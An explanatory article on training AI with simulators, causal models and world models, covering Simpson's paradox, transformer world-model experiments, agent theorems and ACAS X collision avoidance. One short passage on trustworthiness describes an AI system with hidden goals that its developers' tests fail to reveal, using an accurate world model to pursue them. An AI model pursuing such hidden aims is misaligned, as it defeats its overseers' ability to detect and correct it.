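# Training AI on simulations and world models instead of next-token prediction, and what it offers for trustworthy decisions

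## What next-token prediction trains, and what the alternatives change

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, begin their training by predicting text. Given the start of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the piece that followed. Other methods start from the consequences of actions. An engineer can write a simulator for a system to practise in, a network can learn from recordings how a scene changes when a robot arm moves, or a statistician can draw up a causal model of a disease and its treatment. Some methods leave the training unchanged and add a program that rejects any output that breaks a formal rule. The concern behind all these approaches is that a good decision depends on what will happen if somebody acts, whereas text records what people wrote and did.

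### The training objective

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt oss* lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a text-only training set of trillions. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training looks for the model settings that minimise

Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the penalty for one token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the objective using the chain rule of probability, by which these conditional probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole text. Minimising the sum of the penalties is therefore the same as making the recorded text as probable as possible.

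The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Suppose 72% of the medical records with a certain opening continue "recovered" and 28% continue "did not recover". If a model assigns "recovered" probability q, its average penalty is −0.72 log q − 0.28 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.72. So the objective rewards matching the distribution of recorded text, including its errors and its writers' habits.

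The assistants people use are trained with more than next-token prediction. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or takes an action, receives a score, and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. A model rewarded when its code passes a test is learning from a consequence. Language models and the alternatives therefore differ in degree, based on how much of the training depends on consequences and whether anyone can identify the part of the system that predicts them.

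### States, actions and world models

The vocabulary comes from control theory and reinforcement learning. A state is the set of facts about a situation that affect what happens next. For a patient, these might include the severity of the illness, the blood pressure and the drugs already in the blood. An action is what the decision-maker does, such as giving a dose. The transition function, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The decision-maker usually sees only part of the state, through observations such as laboratory results. A policy is the rule or network that chooses an action in each situation. Planning means predicting the consequences of several actions and comparing them before choosing one.

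A world model, in the strict sense, models the transition function, predicting how the state changes when an action is taken. Some researchers use the term more loosely, and Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*, found the field divided between an internal representation of how the world works and a prediction of its future. The computer scientist Yunzhu Li, in Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, prefers "action-conditioned future prediction". That definition excludes a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora, which continues a scene from a text prompt and cannot show what would have happened under a different action. The strict sense is the useful one for decisions, because choosing means comparing the futures that different actions lead to. A simulator is a program or trained network that plays out those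 futures so that a system can practise or be tested in it.

A next-token predictor can learn a transition function. Zhu points out that if the training text alternates between observations and actions, predicting each action teaches the model a policy, and predicting the observation after it teaches the model what the action does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. That proof assumed that the agent sees the full state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removed the assumption. However, the theorem concerns agents that already succeed at many goals, and it does not show that training on ordinary text produces one. Zhu warns that such training does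 not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of interaction. Experiments are needed to establish how well sequence predictors do in practice.

### Where the idea came from

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling. An organism that carried in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. Craik compared this to models used in engineering, such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like a tide but combine oscillations in the same way. Similarly, designers test a ship's model in a tank because that is cheaper than building liners. Craik added that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

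Computer scientists built the idea into learning systems around 1990. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) describes Dyna, which alternates between trial and error in the world and planning on a learned model of it. In a navigation task, one version did both at once and found optimal routes. Also in 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on a similar design that paired a controller with a predictive network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the paper that popularized the term "world model" as a revival of that design with better tools.

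*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent with three parts: a network that compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, a second network that predicted the next list from the current one and the action, and a very small controller that chose the actions. The two networks learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. In a car-racing game, a controller with 867 adjustable numbers averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the game. Without the predictive network, the average was 632. In a second experiment, a shooting game about dodging fireballs, the controller practised entirely inside the network's imitation of the game. It then survived about 1,100 time steps on average in the real game, above the 750 required. However, results varied widely between runs, and under some settings the controller learned tricks that worked only in the imitation.

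### Records that point the wrong way

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a system predicts records or consequences. A hospital has treated 500 patients with a drug and 500 without it. Its doctors tend to give the drug to the sickest patients, so 400 of those who got the drug were severe cases, compared with 100 of those who didn't.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
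|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

A model that perfectly predicts recovery rates from treatment alone will give 58% with the drug and 72% without it. Anyone who picks the option with the higher number will withhold the drug, even though it raises recovery by ten percentage points in both groups. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it doesn't require unusual conditions. *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* describes a simulated vaccine study in which 75% of vaccinated patients had severe lung disease, compared with 25% of unvaccinated patients. The vaccine lowered infections both in patients with severe lung disease and in those without it, but appeared to raise them overall.

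A causal model specifies which variables determine which. Here severity affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's recovery. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as when the hospital gives everyone the drug, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it with the operator "do". The two calculations use the same recovery rates and differ only in their weights:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 58%

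P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 70%

The first line weights the severe and mild groups by their shares of treated patients, 80% and 20%, while the second uses their shares of all 1,000 patients. Repeating the second calculation for withholding the drug from everyone gives 60%, so a decision based on the causal model would be to treat, and one based on the predictor of the records would be not to.

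Adding severity to the predictor's inputs works here, but only because severity preceded treatment. Suppose the same numbers came from a trial in which a coin flip decided who got the drug, and the rows showed high and low blood pressure a week later. The drug itself would then have pushed most patients into the worse row. The pooled figures, 58% against 72%, would measure its true effect, and the hospital should withhold it. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, gives both structures and shows that each can generate exactly the same data. Choosing the right table therefore requires knowing how the data arose, which no quantity of such records can reveal.

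Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, concluded that systems that fit data work at the level of association and cannot answer questions about new interventions. The first claim holds up less well now, because reinforcement learning involves acting and observing the results, and the text that language models read is full of reports of experiments. The mathematics is also disputed. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that ordinary probability notation can express causal questions without a special operator. That may be right, but the hospital still has to put the assumption about what came first into its model, whichever notation it uses.

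The problem in the hospital example was in the records before any model acted, but a separate one appears when a predictor starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. If the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks at random. It then treats its own pick as if the expert had made it, so it predicts the prize with certainty when the true chance is one half. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no evidence about where the prize is. The error also disappears if the model can see where the prize is.

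### Where structure can enter

Designers can build knowledge of consequences into a system through its training data, what it predicts, or a check on its outputs.

Changing the data might mean running a randomised trial, which assigns the drug by chance so that severity no longer influences who gets it. It might also mean using a simulator that generates any number of patients from assumed rules. Changing the predicted quantity can be done with the old records. The model estimates recovery under do(drug), or the patient's next state given a dose, instead of the next entry in the file. The records must include the right variables, so if the hospital never recorded severity, the 70% cannot be estimated this way.

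A check, by contrast, tests an output regardless of how it was produced. A specification defines precisely which outputs are acceptable, and a program called a checker decides whether a given output meets it. A hospital's checker could block every prescription above the maximum dose, but it would not catch the mistake in the example, because "give the drug" and "withhold the drug" would both pass.

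All of these approaches shift work to people, who must write the simulator's rules, draw the causal arrows or draft the specification. Any mistake they make will carry over into the decisions.

### What "trustworthy" can mean

In the weakest sense, a system is trustworthy if its outputs are valid, such as a program that compiles or a dose that is within the limit. The hospital example showed that valid outputs can be little reason to trust a system's decisions.

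Calibration is a stronger property. When a calibrated system gives events a probability of 70%, about 70% of them happen. The hospital's predictor was perfectly calibrated on past records, but it would lose that calibration if the hospital acted on its forecasts and withheld the drug from everyone, because 60% would recover instead of the forecast 72%. A forecast that stays accurate after people act on it can be worse. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) describe a model that correctly predicts short survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. A doctor who sees the forecast may decide that radiotherapy is pointless. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so patients who don't get it die sooner, and the forecast still looks accurate. They argue that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not solve this problem.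 They recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment, or trials that give the prediction model to randomly chosen groups of clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

Pearl claims that causal models are also more reliable when conditions change. Suppose a second hospital has 10% severe cases. If the four recovery rates are the same there, the causal model only needs to be reweighted for the new share of severe cases, and it then predicts recovery rates of 86% with the drug and 76% without. The pooled figures can't be adjusted this way. The advantage depends on knowing which parts have changed and which have stayed the same.

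Some people want reasons they can inspect, and a causal diagram provides them. A doctor can look at one and object that severity did not drive the prescriptions. The diagram can still be wrong, and Pearl notes that for a three-variable diagram like the hospital's, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions. Learned world models are harder to read than causal diagrams. Li told Live Science that predictions expressed as pictures are easier to debug than predictions in a network's internal code. The clinical AI company Nabla expects world models to give regulators an audit trail through a traceable internal state. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) calls this a long-term aspiration.

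The last meaning is that the system has no hidden goals, which are aims that its developers did not intend and their tests fail to reveal. The hospital example does not raise this concern, because a table of recovery rates has no goals. The concern arises once training rewards a system for outcomes, as post-training does for language models and practice in a simulator does for a policy. Better prediction of consequences does not remove it, because a system that had learned the wrong aim would use an accurate world model to pursue that aim more effectively.

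## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: does a sequence predictor learn the world behind the sequence?

If predicting sequences were enough to learn how the world works, there would be less reason to build simulators or causal models. Researchers have tested this in small worlds whose rules they fully know, such as a street map, planets orbiting under gravity or a board game. They train a network on sequences from one of these worlds and check whether it has learned the rules that produced them.

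A network that performs badly may have no model of the world and rely on patterns in the sequences. It may have a partial model that covers only what its training task required, or an accurate model that it fails to apply under unfamiliar conditions. More varied training data might fix the last problem, while a network with no model may need a different training objective.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

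Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks received no map of Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and the 9,846 stretches of street connecting them. One network was trained on shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks.

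Both did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. But predicting legal turns is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

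A stricter test compares two partial routes that reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination. Any directions that are legal after one route must be legal after the other, because the taxi is in the same place. A true map would score 1. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network scored 0.50.

The researchers also reconstructed the map that the networks' routes implied. Their algorithm started from the real intersections and traced thousands of generated routes, adding a street only when no real one fit the route. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. Those routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors could not explain the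 flaws in the network's map.

Finally, the researchers added detours without changing the streets. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal direction from which it could still reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Probability of a random detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
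|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The difference probably arises because random walks are full of wrong turns, so only the network trained on them had practice continuing from odd places. Even that network fell to 51% when the researchers forced it, three-quarters of the time, to take the turn it had rated least likely.

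### Inside the taxi network

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) went back to the random-walk network and examined its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a route. They found a characteristic pattern for each intersection and could use these patterns to identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

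The network might not use a pattern even if researchers can read it, so the researchers tested this by editing the pattern. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its position with the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network chose the turn that was correct from the new position. When they inserted a random intersection's pattern instead, the network chose that turn only 8% of the time. The network also represented streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection increased the most for 77% of streets.

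The network made errors because it lost track of the taxi's position on this map. It stores thousands of intersection patterns in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's pattern can take over, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal weakened sharply on rides that had lasted at least 60 moves and were at least 20 moves from the destination. These situations made up 0.1% of positions under training conditions and 5.4% in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

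This changes the interpretation of the 2024 result for the random-walk network, which had an accurate map but failed to use it reliably on long, unfamiliar rides. The shortest-route network had only a partial model, which is enough for a taxi that never leaves the shortest route. The same method could reliably read the taxi's position from that network at only 13% of intersections, although the network did have an internal signal for the direction of the destination.

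Changing the training objective can also help. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks trained on random walks, one of which also learned to predict its own next internal state. With this addition, the share of street connections they could recover rose from 82% to 95%, but the share of rides without illegal moves rose only from 96.7% to 97.3%. Predicting several tokens ahead can strengthen links that never occur in the data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A simple model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the nonexistent link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. The paper's remedy ties the longer predictions to the network's internal states at the later steps, which made taxi routes legal more often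 and more robust to disturbances.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A network can predict well on one task without learning anything it can use on another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others when several fit the data.

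The researchers first define the state of the world. In Othello, a game played with black and white discs on an 8×8 board, the state is the position of the discs. They then invent small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, for example by assigning 0 or 1 to each board at random. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each of 100 such tasks, with 100 examples per task, and collect every copy's answers for new games. Boards missing from the examples have no single correct answer, so the probe measures whether a copy's answers agree across games instead of whether they are accurate. If the network extrapolates from the board, each copy should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board by different moves, and the copies should often give different answers for games that reach different boards.

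The orbit experiment used a transformer trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe showed that the network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

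The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After seeing the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. With more fine-tuning data, the researchers applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. For one sample of solar systems the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and for four other samples it returned four other formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison model that received the true state recovered the correct law every time.

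The formulas probably mean little, since a formula search will return some formula for almost any set of bad predictions. The comparison model also had an easier task, because it was given masses and distances that the transformer had to infer. Still, the transformer had not learned gravity in a form that a small amount of new data could reveal.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token with a random initial code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

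Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. They kept coordinates as continuous numbers, added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors, and varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, the network's activations encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. The researchers call the first a Keplerian world model, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second a Newtonian one, after the physicist who explained them by a force.

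The mathematics of motion makes the effect of the two-position limit unsurprising. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²

where aₜ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network has to supply the acceleration to predict the curve. The researchers chose this limit because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two positions. Left with a longer history, the network fitted ellipses, and it also made more accurate long-range predictions. Prediction accuracy alone would therefore favour the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would do better in situations unlike the training data. They found the forces by fitting a simple linear formula to the activations, which shows that the information is present but not that the network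 could apply it to a new task.

### Boards, blocks and language models

Some of the best-known evidence that sequence predictors learn world models comes from the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of Othello moves and found that they could read the state of the board from the networks' activations. Editing this internal representation of the board changed which moves the networks predicted.

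Later tests on Othello gave mixed results. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on two of these networks. The one trained on synthetic games still played legally almost every time, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. In the 2025 probe, a transformer trained on Othello games was no better than one without that training at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had discs in the wrong places but allowed exactly the right set of next moves, as one would expect from training that rewards only the next move.

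Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, got a more favourable result in worlds where they could check every rule exactly. STRIPS is a notation for planning problems. A state is a list of true facts, and each action has preconditions, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. For example, to stack block A on block B, the hand must be holding A and B must be clear. Afterwards A is on B, the hand is empty and B is no longer clear. The networks learned from action sequences to predict whether each next action was possible.

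In a world with eight blocks, a standard transformer correctly judged every action in 99.4% of its training sequences, but in only 24% of test sequences, which were up to four times as long. A version whose attention favours the most recent relevant action did so in 99.8% of the longer sequences. Favouring recent actions suits the problem because whether a fact is true depends on the last action that changed it.

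The researchers then had the trained networks output which facts held after each step, and from this wrote out the preconditions and effects of every action. Using rules extracted this way from short sequences, a conventional planning program solved all the test problems in four of the five worlds and 98% in the fifth, a maze. This worked even with standard transformers that failed on long sequences, because they had learned the right rules and the planner could apply them for longer than they could. However, Núñez-Molina and colleagues had trained the networks with labels showing which actions were possible and which facts held at the start and end of each sequence. Ordinary text rarely comes with such labels.

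These networks are all small, and each was built for a single world. There is less evidence about large language models. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a fully specified answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so that score is a poor guide to current systems. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can form a representation from information in a prompt and still fail to use it when needed, much as the taxi network did with its map. Current models are hard to test more fully because these methods need a known world model for comparison, and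 nobody has a complete one for medicine or business.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems approach the question from the other direction, by asking what an agent must have learned if it performs well enough.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect the variables it is about. They assume that the best decision depends on how those variables are distributed, and that the agent decides nearly optimally under all local interventions and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention fixes or alters a variable without regard to the others. Then, apart from finely balanced exceptions, the agent's decisions across all these changes determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.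 If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* concerns new goals instead of changed worlds. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities stay fixed. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and does not choose at random. It must handle goals made up of as many as n steps, achieving each with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can observe its choices can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

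√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points. The proof uses a series of bets. In each one, the agent can aim for an action to produce a certain result either at most k times in a run of attempts or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one side, and a competent agent tends to pick the likelier one. Raising k until the agent switches sides gives a rough estimate of how often the action produces that result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that agents that choose partly at random must also encode such a model, provided δ is below one half.

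The taxi network trained on shortest routes does not contradict these theorems, because it fails as soon as detours begin and so does not meet their conditions. *General agents contain world models* also proves that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not encode a transition model. An agent can also succeed at many goals in one environment without knowing which of two variables that change at the same time causes the other, but it needs to know this to adapt to changed environments. In the hospital example, the right treatment depended on whether severity came before the drug.

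"Encode" here means only that an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The theorem does not locate a model inside the network or show that the agent plans with it. It applies however the agent was trained. The experiment that tested the extraction method used a world of 20 states and five actions, and extracting a model of a hospital or a city this way would be far harder.

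*General agents contain world models* treats the result as a reason to follow the computer scientist Yann LeCun's proposal to train world models explicitly, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. The same result could support training the agent first and extracting its model afterwards, which the paper suggests as a way to improve safety. But the theorem guarantees an accurate model only once the agent is good at long tasks, and by then people may need the model to decide whether to let the agent act.

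## Aircraft collision avoidance: decisions computed from a model written by experts

In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers wrote a model of the world and then computed the decisions from it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads the development of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that advise a pilot or a drone how to avoid another aircraft in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xu is for drones, and ACAS Xr will be for helicopters.

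Large airliners already carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows a long list of if-then rules. The rules project both aircraft forward in straight lines and assume that pilots respond five seconds after an advisory. In 2002, TCAS advised one of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, to climb and the other to descend. The crew advised to climb descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other crew, but its rules did not allow this. Engineers later added a rule for that situation. Because the rules interact, each change can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

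### From a model of flight to a table of costs

ACAS X replaces the rules with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and a penalty for each outcome. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its state has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The actions are advisories such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The transition probabilities account for random vertical acceleration by the other aircraft, called the intruder, and for random delay in the pilot's response.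 A collision has a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one.

Dynamic programming finds the cheapest action in every state by working backwards from the moment of a potential collision, when the cost of each state depends only on whether the aircraft have collided. One step earlier, the expected cost of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

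where c(s, a) is the immediate cost and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost available from the next state, s′. The lowest Q(s, a) over all actions becomes V(s), and the calculation moves back another step. There are more possible flight paths than particles in the universe, but this method never has to list them. In 2012, the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

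In flight, the system uses its sensors once a second to estimate how likely each state is. For each action, it averages the costs in the table, weighted by those probabilities. It then chooses the action with the lowest average.

Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. If two aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude and are still well apart, the best action in a simplified version of the model is to wait, though nobody wrote this as a rule. Random movements will soon put one aircraft above the other, and an early alert might send them the wrong way.

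### How an assumption about pilots changes the advice

A one-step example with invented numbers shows how much the decision depends on the model. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert, so preventing one collision is worth 100 alerts. The collision risk is 0.02 if the pilot carries on and 0.001 if the pilot climbs.

| | Cost of alert | Collision risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
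| No alert | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Alert, every pilot climbs | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Alert, 60% of pilots ignore it | 0.01 | 0.0124 | 0.0224 |

If every pilot obeys, the system should issue the alert. If 60% ignore it, the risk after an alert is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0124, and the alert's drawbacks outweigh the reduction in risk. The decision changes once about 47% of pilots ignore the alert, even though the aircraft's positions and speeds are the same in each case.

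Assumptions about pilots have a similar effect in more realistic models. When Kochenderfer and colleagues assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, the best action in the last five seconds was not to alert, because an alert could no longer help. When they allowed for immediate responses, alerts were still worthwhile later in the encounter. The model used to compute the ACAS X table therefore includes a wide range of response delays.

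Pilots' compliance may also depend on how the system behaves, and a model that treats compliance as a fixed number leaves this out. In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal procedures with no risk of collision, and unnecessary alerts can make pilots distrust the system.

Setting the costs also involves judgement. The developers spent 15 months alternating between running simulations and adjusting the logic, and they had to balance safety and disruption in a way that would satisfy the FAA, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Engineers therefore set a number like the 0.01 in the example partly by adjusting it until the system behaves acceptably.

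### Testing and approval

Testing the table only in the model that produced it would not reveal that model's mistakes, so the developers also test it in encounter models, which they fit to radar recordings of real flights. One statistical network draws the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and another moves them forward step by step. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) report that the data for such models grew from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites to 427,367 at 134 sites.

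The main measure of safety is the number of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X reduced these to 4.8% of the number without any system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. It also issued 56% fewer alerts than TCAS when aircraft were passing each other with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet, but 38% more when they were approaching parallel runways. The developers had not included parallel approaches in the model used to compute the table.

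Near collisions are so rare that a simulation may need billions of ordinary encounters to estimate their probability. Engineers can instead simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correct the estimate for the difference. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies another method to prototypes of ACAS X, using reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures. The developers also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, followed by nine months of ordinary flights across the United States. The ordinary flights led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

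RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The standard for ACAS Xa, DO-385A, includes the decision logic as computer code, and an FAA order, TSO-C219, sets out how manufacturers can build compliant equipment. However, regulations still required TCAS in late 2025. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) describes ACAS X as an upgrade the laboratory was still testing that July. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, ending nine years without a mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in the world. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended and that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr.

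### Compressing the table into neural networks

The ACAS Xu table, which holds left and right turn advice for drones, takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Unlike the table, which has a finite number of entries, the networks give an output for every value of their continuous inputs, so no number of simulations can cover every input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can prove properties of such networks.

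Each network contains 300 units that output their input or zero, whichever is larger. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which a standard algorithm can handle. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. During the search, it temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input, then corrects the mismatch. It splits the problem into two cases only when a unit needs repeated corrections. If the search rules out every case, the property holds for all inputs in the chosen range.

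| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved on all |
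| Four properties about particular situations, such as a strong right turn if the intruder is close and approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The last violation was a real mistake, because the network's output differed from the table's. The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable, because the networks tended strongly to repeat the previous advisory. In that case, the researchers had written a property that the system did not need to satisfy.

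Even the successful proofs could be wrong, because Reluplex used rounded numbers to run faster. *Reluplex* states that its safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer.

The proofs also do not show that the networks match the table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks agreed with it in 92% to 99% of the states where it advises no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it advises a turn. High average accuracy can therefore hide errors in the rare situations the system is designed for.

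Boniol and colleagues also shrank the table without changing the advice in any state. They used a binary decision diagram, which represents the table as a series of yes-or-no questions and merges branches that lead to the same answers. Each of the five ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory, shrank from 944 megabytes to less than 3 megabytes. But the diagrams do not store the costs, so they cannot yet handle encounters with several intruders.

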